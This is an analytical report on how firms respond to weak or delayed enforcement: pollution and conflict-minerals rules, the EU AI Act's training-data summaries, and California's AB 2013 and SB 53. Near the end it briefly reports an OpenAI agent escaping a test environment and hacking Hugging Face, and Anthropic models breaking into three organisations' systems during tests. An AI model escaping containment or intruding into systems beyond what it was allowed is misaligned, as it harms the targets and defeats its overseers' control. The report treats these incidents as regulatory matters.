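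American evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct*, found that companies had to correct their published accounts less often if they were near an office of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or in an area with more past enforcement. Kedia and Rajgopal suggest that these companies knew more about enforcement. But the SEC was also more likely to investigate companies near its offices, so they may simply have faced a greater risk of being investigated.

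### When a regulator steps back

On 26 March 2020, the EPA announced that it did not expect to penalise firms for missing routine monitoring and reporting if it agreed that the COVID-19 pandemic was the cause. Pollution limits still applied, but a plant that stopped measuring its emissions was less likely to be caught exceeding the limits. The agency later set the policy to end on 31 August, according to Brookings' *Amid COVID-19, don't ignore the links between poor air quality*.

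Persico and Johnson (2021), in *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared counties with many industrial sites that must report toxic releases to counties with fewer. After the EPA announced that it would cut back enforcement during COVID, pollution rose by 11.8% in the first group relative to the second. Their working paper, *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (2020), used six sites as the cutoff between the groups and adjusted for stay-at-home orders and distance travelled, measured from phone data. Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* adds that pollution did not rise after the same date in 2017, 2018 or 2019, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

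Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases* reports that the EPA's head, Andrew Wheeler, dismissed the research. Better reasons for caution are that the monitors measured a county's air rather than any plant's emissions, and that the pandemic was disrupting production and maintenance in the same weeks, perhaps more in industrial counties. The study also can't show whether plants chose to pollute because they expected no penalty or had too few staff to run their equipment properly.

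Withdrawing enforcement had much less effect in the case of a rule about conflict minerals. Since 2014 many companies listed in the US have had to disclose whether the tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold in their products may come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profit from mining. Companies with reason to believe they do must investigate their suppliers and file a fuller report. On 7 April 2017, after a court had struck down part of the rule, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the investigation and the fuller report. The SEC's acting chair could hardly imagine a reason to enforce these requirements, according to National Law Review's *Conflict Minerals Report No Longer Required* (2017). But the rule remained law, and the commission could have overruled its staff.

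Most companies kept filing conflict minerals disclosures. Cooley PubCo's *Conflict minerals benchmarking study analyzes filings for 2016* (2017) reports that 1,153 companies had filed by 10 July 2017, down 5.6% from the previous year. Of the 125 that did not file a fuller report, 95 filed nothing and only 30 filed the short form that the SEC staff had offered to accept, according to JD Supra. Cooley PubCo's *GAO report on conflict minerals 2017* (2018) notes that three companies in the GAO's sample of that year's filings cited the SEC staff's statement as a reason for leaving out the report.

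The statement came less than two months before that year's deadline, when companies had already done most of the work, so later filings are a better test of its effect. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021) counted 1,117 companies filing in 2018 and 1,057 in 2020, but the number had been falling since 2014, and SEC officials suggested mergers and product changes as possible causes. Among companies that investigated their suppliers, 37% reported in 2017 that their minerals might come from the region. The figure was 35% in 2018, 17% in 2019 and 38% in 2020, with a margin of error of up to 10 points each year. The 2019 drop was large but did not last. Machine Design's *Conflict Minerals in the Supply Chain* reports that the statement confused some suppliers and made them slower to share information.

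These filings had never been very informative. In 2020 only about 4% of the companies that investigated could tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups. The quality of reporting was therefore about as low after the withdrawal as before it.

The SEC's threat was probably not the main reason companies filed. *Supply Chain Due Diligence Impacts and Avoidance through Legal Havens* (2025) describes damage to reputation as the rule's main sanction, and customers and campaigners could still read the reports after the staff statement. Companies also had the procedures in place by 2017, so repeating them cost less than setting them up. By contrast, a plant saves money every day it runs its pollution controls less, which may be one reason the EPA's announcement seems to have had a larger effect.

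In July 2025 Congress went further than either agency and reduced the fine for missing fuel-economy standards to zero, though the standards remained law. The road-safety agency then told carmakers that they would owe nothing for model years back to 2022. Carmakers no longer had to guess how likely they were to be fined.

So far, the evidence of how carmakers responded consists mainly of their own statements. Ford's chief executive told investors that looser emissions rules could be worth billions of dollars to the company. In October 2025, General Motors announced a $1.6 billion charge for scaling back its electric car plans, which it blamed on weaker emissions rules and the end of tax credits for buyers. The charge was a real loss, but the company's explanation can't show how much of it resulted from the absence of fines. Managers also have a reason to blame federal policy for plans that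 were too optimistic. Any effect on the efficiency of new cars will take years to measure, because carmakers had already designed the next few years' models.

The change hurt makers of electric cars. They sell credits to rivals that miss the standards, and few rivals will pay much for credits when the fine is zero. Tesla had earned about $2.8 billion in 2024 from regulatory credits, including those under state and foreign rules.

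### Firms that prepared for a postponed rule

Delaying a rule can hurt firms that prepared for it, even if the rule survives. The EU's deforestation regulation bars companies from selling coffee, cocoa, palm oil, wood and several other products unless they can trace them to land that has not been cleared since 2020. Large companies were supposed to comply from 30 December 2024. Legislators postponed the date by a year just before it arrived, and in December 2025 they postponed it again, to 30 December 2026. The Commission had asked for the second delay because it feared that its own computer system would be overwhelmed, and companies that were ready to comply lost money as a result.

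Suppose a chocolate maker spent €10 million on a tracing system that costs €2 million a year to run, and had it ready in December 2024. The EU's two-year delay then cost it about €1.7 million in interest at 8%, plus €4 million if it kept the system running. A rival that had done nothing avoided both costs and could keep buying cheaper cocoa of unknown origin. The next time the EU announces a deadline, the chocolate maker has good reason to wait too, and the EU's postponement of AI duties creates the same risk.

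Firms that have prepared for a rule sometimes defend it. Nestlé and Ferrero were among the food companies that publicly opposed the second postponement, while forest owners' groups and several governments wanted relief. Chrysler likewise defended fuel economy rules in the 1980s.

A firm that has already invested in compliance has a reason to lobby for the rule only if the profit it would gain from its rivals having to comply exceeds the running costs it would save without the rule. The chocolate maker's system costs €2 million a year to run, so if the rule would bring it €5 million a year from rivals with higher costs, it gains €3 million a year and should defend the rule. If the rule would bring in only €1 million a year, the company is better off without it, even though it has already spent €10 million. Companies that can switch their systems off cheaply are therefore unreliable allies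 for anyone defending the rule.

Lobbying is also most likely when a few large firms have prepared for the rule, because each gains enough to pay for the effort. Governments may welcome their support, but the same firms would defend a mistaken rule just as keenly if it kept their rivals' costs high.

### Ways to make a threat believable

Mandatory penalties are one way to deal with a reluctant regulator. Since 2000, for example, California has required its water regulators to fine dischargers at least $3,000 for each serious violation. In their later work on frequent violators, Shimshack and Ward point out that imposing sanctions is politically difficult for regulators because communities, industries and politicians put pressure on them. That pressure is less useful against an official who has no discretion.

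A legislature can still change automatic penalties. Fuel-economy fines followed a fixed formula, but Congress set the rate in it to zero. Automatic penalties also apply to firms that break a rule by accident, and they continue to apply after everyone has realised that the rule was a mistake.

Whether that loss of flexibility is worth accepting depends on how well the government understands what it is regulating. Suppose an automatic penalty is worth 8 if the rule is sound, because firms prepare, and costs 50 if the rule is mistaken and the regulator has to enforce it anyway. If there is a 10% chance of a mistake, the penalty is worth

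0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 50 = 2.2

on average. At a 20% chance it does more harm than good, by 3.6. A government can limit the damage by setting a date to review the rule, but firms then have a reason to wait for the review and lobby to influence it.

A small penalty can deter firms more than a large one if they think the regulator is more willing to impose it. Suppose compliance costs a firm 4. If its managers see a 10% chance of a penalty of 30, the expected penalty is 3, so they ignore the rule. If they see a 60% chance of a penalty of 8, the expected penalty is 4.8, so they comply. The paper mills responded strongly to fines that were modest for a large plant. But a firm whose compliance cost is 9 would rather pay a fine of 8, even if the fine were certain. Small fines therefore work badly where compliance is expensive, unless firms expect larger fines to follow.

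A regulator with few staff can also try to push an industry past its tipping point by concentrating on a few violators at a time. If the results for paper mills hold elsewhere, the first cases should also influence firms that the regulator has not yet reached. The drawback is that the regulator treats similar violators differently, and those further down the list can break the rule for longer. The first few cases are also especially important to win, because if the regulator loses one in court, every firm learns about the weakness at the same time.

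Private lawsuits protect a rule if the agency that enforces it changes its policy. When the SEC staff announced their policy on conflict minerals, Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals* warned companies that the policy would not bind courts in private cases. Some later supply chain laws rely on courts more directly. *Supply Chain Due Diligence Impacts and Avoidance through Legal Havens* explains that France's law lets people seek compensation for harm linked to a company's inadequate plan for preventing abuses.

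A government can't easily call off private claimants if it finds that the rule does more harm than good. These claimants also choose their own cases, and may sue companies that can afford a large settlement rather than those that cause the most damage. If the rule is vague, courts in different places may interpret it differently for years. All this makes the threat of enforcement more durable, but it also makes it harder for a company to know how to comply.

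### Auditors that firms don't choose

These penalties do little if the regulator doesn't know who broke the rule. Governments often rely on private auditors to check compliance, but an auditor who reports a violation may lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution.

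During the two-year experiment, some plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors checked the auditors by repeating some of their measurements. Under the existing system, auditors had systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The new arrangement made auditors more truthful, so far fewer plants were falsely reported as compliant, and plants under it then reduced their pollution.

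Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most studies of enforcement, because plants couldn't choose which system they joined. The treatment combined several changes, though, so the main results don't show whether the random choice of auditor, the fixed fee or the repeated measurements mattered most. The state's pollution regulator approved the changes and took part in the research, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Plants may have cut pollution because they expected this regulator to act on honest reports, so honest auditors might achieve less where firms expect the regulator to do nothing.

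Such a system needs reliable funding and staff to check the auditors' work. An auditor new to a plant may also miss things that a regular one would notice. Where few people have the necessary skills, as with new technology, there may not be enough independent auditors to assign.

Compulsory audits also have to cover firms whether or not they claim to be doing well. Under the SEC's guidance on conflict minerals, a company needed an independent audit only if it chose to declare a product free of minerals that funded armed groups. In 2017, only 16 of more than 1,100 companies filed one. A company that made no such claim avoided the cost of the audit and the risk of a bad result.

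## What did AI developers do in the EU's year without enforcement?

The AI Act requires anyone who releases a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it. This duty has no exemption like the one in the American rule on conflict minerals, which let a company avoid an audit by making no claims about its minerals. Researchers looked for the summaries before and after 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine developers that had not published one.

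### Nine days' notice

The European Commission published the template for the public summary of training content on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish a summary began to apply on 2 August. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe a six-page form in three parts. The developer identifies itself and the model, lists its sources of data (public datasets, private datasets, web pages, users and other AI models), and explains how it handled copyright holders' objections and illegal content. The Commission says the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. Summaries for models on the market before August 2025 are not due until 2 August 2027.

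The Commission had few substitutes for fines during the first year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that it would rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists. But the panel had only "recently" held its first meeting as the year was ending, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission also needed a developer's consent to examine its model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to one of its models, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet led to access.

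### From no summaries to eighty

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began to apply. Google followed with Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral with its 3-series models soon afterwards. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), all three companies described their training data in no more than a few sentences of the models' documentation, with far less detail than the template calls for. OpenAI described GPT-5's data in one sentence that named no dataset or website.

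In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers: the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish volunteer project SpeakLeash, Hugging Face and Bria AI. They also found a Microsoft file that resembled the template but was not presented as the required summary. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March that the leading developers still had not published any summaries.

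By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had assessed 39 public summaries and found 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries by 2 December, with 46 models lacking one.

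| Date | Summaries found | Models missing one | Leading developers with at least one, out of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | 5, one of them doubtful | not counted | 0 |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | at least 5 |
| 2 December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 6 |

The share of tracked models with a summary did not rise after August. It was 39 out of 59 (about 66%) and then 80 out of 126 (about 63%). Neither figure is a reliable compliance rate, because the list more than doubled in four months and developers keep adding models to it. The researchers also have to decide what counts as a separate model. Google publishes one document for a whole family of models, so it might say that it has covered some of the 14 Google models listed as missing a summary. Microsoft's summaries for old models, such as Phi-1 from 2023, raise the share even though they were not due before 2027, if at all. The list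 also omits models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot.

Seven months after the duty began, none of the six leading companies had published a summary, but at least five had done so within a week of the enforcement date. Not all of them went back to fill the gaps. Anthropic has summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, but the lab could find none for six earlier models, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6, that it thinks needed one. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the lab notes that Sol might not need one if it is only a modified version of Luna.

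### What the grades measure

The researchers gave each summary one grade for transparency, which reflects how clear, complete, consistent and correct it is, and another for usefulness, which reflects how easily people can find, understand and act on it. Their method has 242 items. An evaluator marks each one as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0) and gives more weight to the important ones. If one item had a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1, a developer that half answered the first and fully answered the second would score

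(3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 4 = 62.5%.

In January the summary for Apertus, the Swiss initiative's family of models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's file on its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered a question about training on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The summaries that arrived by August mostly got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. In December, 27 of the 64 graded summaries had a D+ or worse for usefulness, including every one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The AI Accountability Lab found some of the documents only by accident. OpenAI, for instance, had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its models. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying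 which edition, so a publisher can't check whether its pages were included. The template also has a question about which web domains the developer collected content from, but in August no developer had named them. Some, including Mistral, did not name the software that collects the pages, which a website owner needs to know to block it.

A poor grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law, because the researchers counted the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who filled them in. One person graded each summary and a second checked the result, which is a weaker safeguard than two independent grades. The researchers also favour disclosure, and in August they accused most developers of box-ticking. But the finding that domain names were missing doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of quality.

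Grades have improved little since enforcement began. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, has the same grades as GPT-5.2, a C+ and a D+. So far the leading developers have responded to enforcement by publishing documents, much as German firms lengthened their privacy policies without making them easier to read.

### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests to developers in late August 2026. Mätzler's date of 24 August is more plausible than Mondaq's 29 August, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent them to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

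The requests covered two subjects. According to Mondaq, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. These had not published detailed summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays an interview Virkkunen gave to the news site Euractiv, adds some detail. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and what they do with the recommendations of outside testers. (Some reports apply the figure of 30 to the requests as a whole.)

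Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some. This fits the Commission's preference for talking first. The practice also gives developers a way to put off a formal request by attending meetings, which is much less burdensome than disclosing where their data came from.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title makes them sound optional, and Mondaq says that companies can decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, but that requests about general-purpose models are binding. In Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen likewise said that answering would become mandatory in August 2026. Lawfare puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request at 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5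 million, whichever is higher, but Mondaq puts it at 3% or €15 million. Article 101 as adopted supports Mondaq's figure, because it sets one maximum for all the breaches it covers. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €100 million by Lawfare's figures and €300 million by Mondaq's.

The best sign that the requests changed behaviour comes from China. In early August the researchers had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also published summaries. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among those that received requests. But the Commission has not said which ones, and the three companies may already have been preparing their summaries.

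By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine, but four months is too short to conclude much from that. The Commission's detailed rules for testing models and imposing fines entered into force only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules give a developer the right to see the file and reply in writing to preliminary findings before any decision.

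### Does the Act reach models still in testing?

The first serious legal dispute is about safety rather than training data. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They told the Commission when it did not yet have the power to fine them, although a company about to announce an incident anyway loses little by telling a regulator first.

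*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the recipients in her speeches, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also identifies them.

The Act exempts research and testing that takes place before a developer puts a model on the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission has no authority over what happened in these tests. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, as Arab48 reports. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, takes a position between the two, arguing that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers might not have to report future ones. (Herbosch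 is a member of the Commission's scientific panel, which held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.)

If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would accept the exemption, it will consider enforcement of the duties that apply during testing half as likely as it otherwise would, however determined the Commission is. The exemption would also give developers a reason to keep a risky model in-house for longer. A court ruling or an amendment would settle the question, but either could take years.

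### Who signed the code of practice

In July 2025 the EU also published a voluntary code of practice that independent experts had drafted. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can follow the code to show that they meet their legal duties. The AI Office expects developers that have not signed it to show this in some other way.

If signing reflected a real intention to comply, signatories should have published better summaries or published them sooner. The lab's list shows little evidence that they did.

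| Developer | Code of practice | Transparency | Usefulness | Models without a summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | signed | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | signed | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | signed | C+ | C | 14 |
| Microsoft | signed | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Mistral | signed | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | signed the safety chapter only | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Meta | did not sign | C | D+ | 0 |

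OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all signed the code of practice by the time Open Future found no adequate summary from any of them. A year later their grades were much the same as those of xAI and Meta, which had rejected the transparency chapter. The numbers of missing summaries are harder to compare, because Google has released many more models than xAI. Developers that refused to sign may also have expected closer scrutiny and taken more care. Still, developers risked little by signing during a year without fines, so signing was not strong evidence of what they would do. Regulators had also hardly started watching them, and Short and Toffel's study of American factories found that voluntary promises held best where regulators were watching closely.

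### The deadline that moved

While developers of general-purpose models waited for August 2026, companies that make or use high-risk AI systems were preparing for the same date. The European Commission proposed a delay in late 2025, explaining that its consultations that year had revealed problems with putting the Act into practice. Legislators then postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. According to National Law Review, the change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

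A company that needed nine months to prepare therefore had to decide whether to start in about November 2025, when the delay was only a proposal. If it went ahead, it bore the same kinds of cost as the chocolate maker in the earlier example, which was ready too soon for the EU's deforestation rule. It may recover some of the money if its customers value tested software, or if preparing revealed a fault that it would otherwise have found too late.

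Nobody seems to have measured what companies lost, or how many stopped work, when the Commission proposed the delay. The Commission's announcement gives the new dates but does not mention companies that had prepared for the old date.

The date for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. During 2026, developers of these models could see that the EU was willing to postpone parts of the Act, but that the proposals would not move their own enforcement date.

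### Why did the developers wait?

Doubt about enforcement is the obvious explanation for the missing summaries, but the pattern doesn't require it. Suppose that publishing a summary costs a developer €100,000 a month in extra legal and competitive risk, and that it is certain to be fined €50 million if it has published nothing by August 2026. Publishing in August 2025 costs it €1.2 million more than waiting a year and saves it nothing. A developer with no doubts at all would wait until the last moment before fines became possible. (The law did not permit this wait, since the duty already applied. It only left the breach unpunished.)

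A developer that was sure the Commission would never act would have had no reason to publish in the summer of 2026. All six leading developers eventually published something, so this doesn't describe them, though it may describe some of the Chinese developers before the requests arrived. The leading developers may have expected the Commission to check whether a summary existed but not whether it was any good, which would explain both the timing and the low grades.

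Under the GDPR, the duty and the power to punish began on the same day, and firms rewrote their German privacy policies in that quarter. Under the AI Act, the power to punish began a year after the duty, and the leading developers acted close to the later date. This is fairly good evidence that the power to punish mattered more to them than the duty did. The evidence would be stronger if the two laws had given similar notice, but firms had two years to study the final text of the GDPR, while AI developers saw the template nine days before they had to use it.

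Developers may have needed time to prepare. Blankvoort and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January 2026 that they were working on understanding the requirements. The researchers reply that small teams with far less money had already managed it. That comparison is a little unfair, because Bria had trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little information, and an open project that has published its datasets has less to gather than a company with many private sources. Preparation time is a reasonable explanation for the delay in autumn 2025 but a poor one for March 2026, by which time California's training-data law also required developers to disclose some of the same information. It also doesn't explain why the eventual summaries had so little detail, since developers can easily look up which edition of Common Crawl they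 used.

Open Future suggested that developers were also waiting for a rival to publish the first full summary. The first to name its sources would attract attention from journalists and copyright holders, while later ones could copy whatever had proved safe. The leading developers all published within a few months of each other, but a shared deadline would have produced the same result.

Fear of copyright suits is the explanation that best fits what the summaries contain. Developers left out the details that would help someone sue them, above all the names of the websites they had copied. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, claiming that it had taken users' comments to train its models, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summaries about which websites Anthropic had used. The law is also unsettled. In July the European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that the EU's Court of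 Justice had yet to rule on a copyright exception that allows automated copying for data analysis. Open Future offers a milder explanation, that full summaries would reveal no trade secrets, only that all the large developers had used nearly everything on the public web, which they would rather not admit.

The risk of copyright suits can explain why a developer would publish a summary but leave out the most important part, the names of the websites. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, which makes the largest possible fine €600 million, and sees a 5% chance of that fine if it doesn't name the websites. The expected penalty is €30 million. If naming them would add €50 million to its expected losses in court, it does better to leave them out. Some New York employers may have made the same calculation about publishing the results of their bias audits. Copyright can't explain the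 timing, however, since a publisher could sue as easily before August 2026 as after it.

The EU could change this calculation without raising the fine. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) describes a consultation, open until 3 November, on possible reforms to copyright law. One idea is to link the transparency duties to a presumption that a developer used a work unless it can prove otherwise. If keeping quiet added €40 million to the developer's expected losses in court, it would cost €70 million in all, and naming the websites would become cheaper.

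## How have AI developers treated US state laws and their own pledges?

In January 2026, researchers checked six leading developers and could not find an EU training-data summary from any of them. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had each published a description of their training data under California's AB 2013, which has required one from developers of generative AI systems since 1 January 2026. California's fines look far smaller than the EU's, but the state could enforce its law from the first day, and developers could comply, or claim to, with a short page of general statements.

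### What developers published in California

The summary has to address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected and first used them (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). There is no template for it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the law's vagueness to lobbying. The bill first required "a description" of the data, and legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets.

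AB 2013 names no enforcer. Enforcement would probably come through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Courts decide case by case what counts as one violation, so the expected penalty is hard to estimate. A missing summary might cost $2,500 if a court treated it as one violation, or $250 million if the court counted a violation for each of 100,000 users. Private claimants are a weaker threat. Shen and colleagues explain that these claimants must have lost money because of the missing disclosure itself, and that they can't collect civil penalties.

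Developers had mixed evidence about whether California would enforce its AI training data transparency law, AB 2013. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that the attorney general had issued no guidance and brought no case when the law took effect. But the state's justice department had asked for money to monitor and enforce the law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

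OpenAI's summary lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that its data may include copyrighted material. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's summary the most detailed of the three, but found none of them specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

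Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, compared Anthropic's summary with the law item by item.

| What the law asks for | Anthropic's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Number of data points, in ranges if necessary | "billions of tokens" of text, plus images and multimedia |
| Period in which the data was collected | Varies by model, with a reference to each model's documentation |
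| Dates when the datasets were first used | None given |
| Whether the data includes aggregate consumer information | It may, if the web pages or acquired datasets contain any |

A token is a word or part of a word, and Meta trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion of them, so "billions" is probably far too low. Johnston also checked the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's latest public model, and found no collection period. The summary omits the pirated books that came to light in a copyright case against Anthropic. Its file name still contained the word "DRAFT", and a program that detects machine-written text classified all of it as AI-generated.

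Johnston concludes that the summary falls short of the law's minimum. No court or regulator has said so, and Johnston runs a watchdog group, the Midas Project, that often criticises AI companies. Still, anyone can easily confirm that the dates are missing. An AI-written summary could be accurate, but an unedited one would suggest that Anthropic didn't expect anyone in authority to examine it closely.

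The developers met California's deadline and missed the EU's, although the EU's maximum fine is much larger. One explanation is that California could punish them immediately and the European Commission could not. Another is that California's law was easier to satisfy, because the EU's template requires much more. Either would lead to the same behaviour, so this comparison can't distinguish between them. In both places, developers left out details that could help someone sue them, which Shen and colleagues think may be rational.

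### Why would a firm sue over a weak law?

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, published a summary too, but only after going to court. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and published a limited disclosure the next day. It argues that the law forces it to speak, which would violate the First Amendment, that it takes trade secrets without compensation, and that it is too vague.

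In Oliver's terms this is defiance, which she expected where enforcement is weak. But a firm certain that nobody will enforce a rule has little reason to pay lawyers to fight it. Suppose a fuller summary would cost a developer $50 million in lost secrets, a lawsuit costs $3 million, and the developer has a 20% chance of winning. If *q* is the chance that California would otherwise force it to publish the fuller summary, suing saves the developer

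0.2 × 50 × *q* = 10*q*

on average, in millions of dollars. It should sue only if *q* is above 0.3. Below that, it does better to publish something vague and wait.

A developer may also challenge one law to weaken others. If a win would free it from later disclosure rules that would cost it another $20 million, the case is worth an extra $4 million, and the developer should sue even if it thinks California will never enforce AB 2013. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, call xAI's case the first challenge to transparency laws as applied to the AI industry, and warn that a win would give companies a model for challenging other transparency laws. (Both work for a group that filed a brief against xAI.) The suit is therefore good evidence that xAI expects some disclosure law to be enforced, but weaker evidence that it expects California to enforce AB 2013.

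xAI's own statements about enforcement need similar caution. A company that challenges a law before anyone has enforced it generally has to show a federal court that it faces a credible threat, so xAI had to argue that California might act. The state argued that xAI had no standing to sue, yet declined to rule out enforcement. According to PPC Land (2026), the judge took this refusal, together with xAI's evident wish to disclose no more, as proof of a credible threat. Weld (2026), in *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*, reports xAI's complaint that the state had still not properly told the court whether it planned to act. California had good reason to stay silent. A promise not to enforce might have ended the case, but it would also have told every other developer that the law was safe to ignore.

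On 4 March 2026 the judge refused to block the law while the case continued. He found xAI's account of its trade secrets too general, because xAI never said how its datasets differed from its competitors'. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that was not enough for an injunction. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI. Popular AI notes, however, that one of them asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers still have to publish the information the law requires.

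Nine days before the hearing, the same court issued a ruling that both sides can use. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the judges let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but blocked its requirements to report supply-chain emissions and climate-related financial risks. Training data is arguably a fact about a company's own product, which helps California, but the ruling also shows that the court will strike down disclosure duties it thinks go too far.

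### Making developers keep their own safety rules

California's SB 53 also took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit these risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

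Developers mostly complied early, at least formally. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025. But the leading developers had already written safety frameworks under earlier pledges, so the law probably caused less of this work than the dates suggest. Compliance with SB 53 also reveals less than compliance with AB 2013, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj points out.

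Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, a penalty the pledges lacked. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of such a failure when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI itself rated as highly capable at hacking. The group said the release lacked safeguards, required by OpenAI's framework, against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it had followed the law. Whether a developer has broken the law can therefore depend on wording that the developer wrote. Because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, the law gives developers a reason to promise less.

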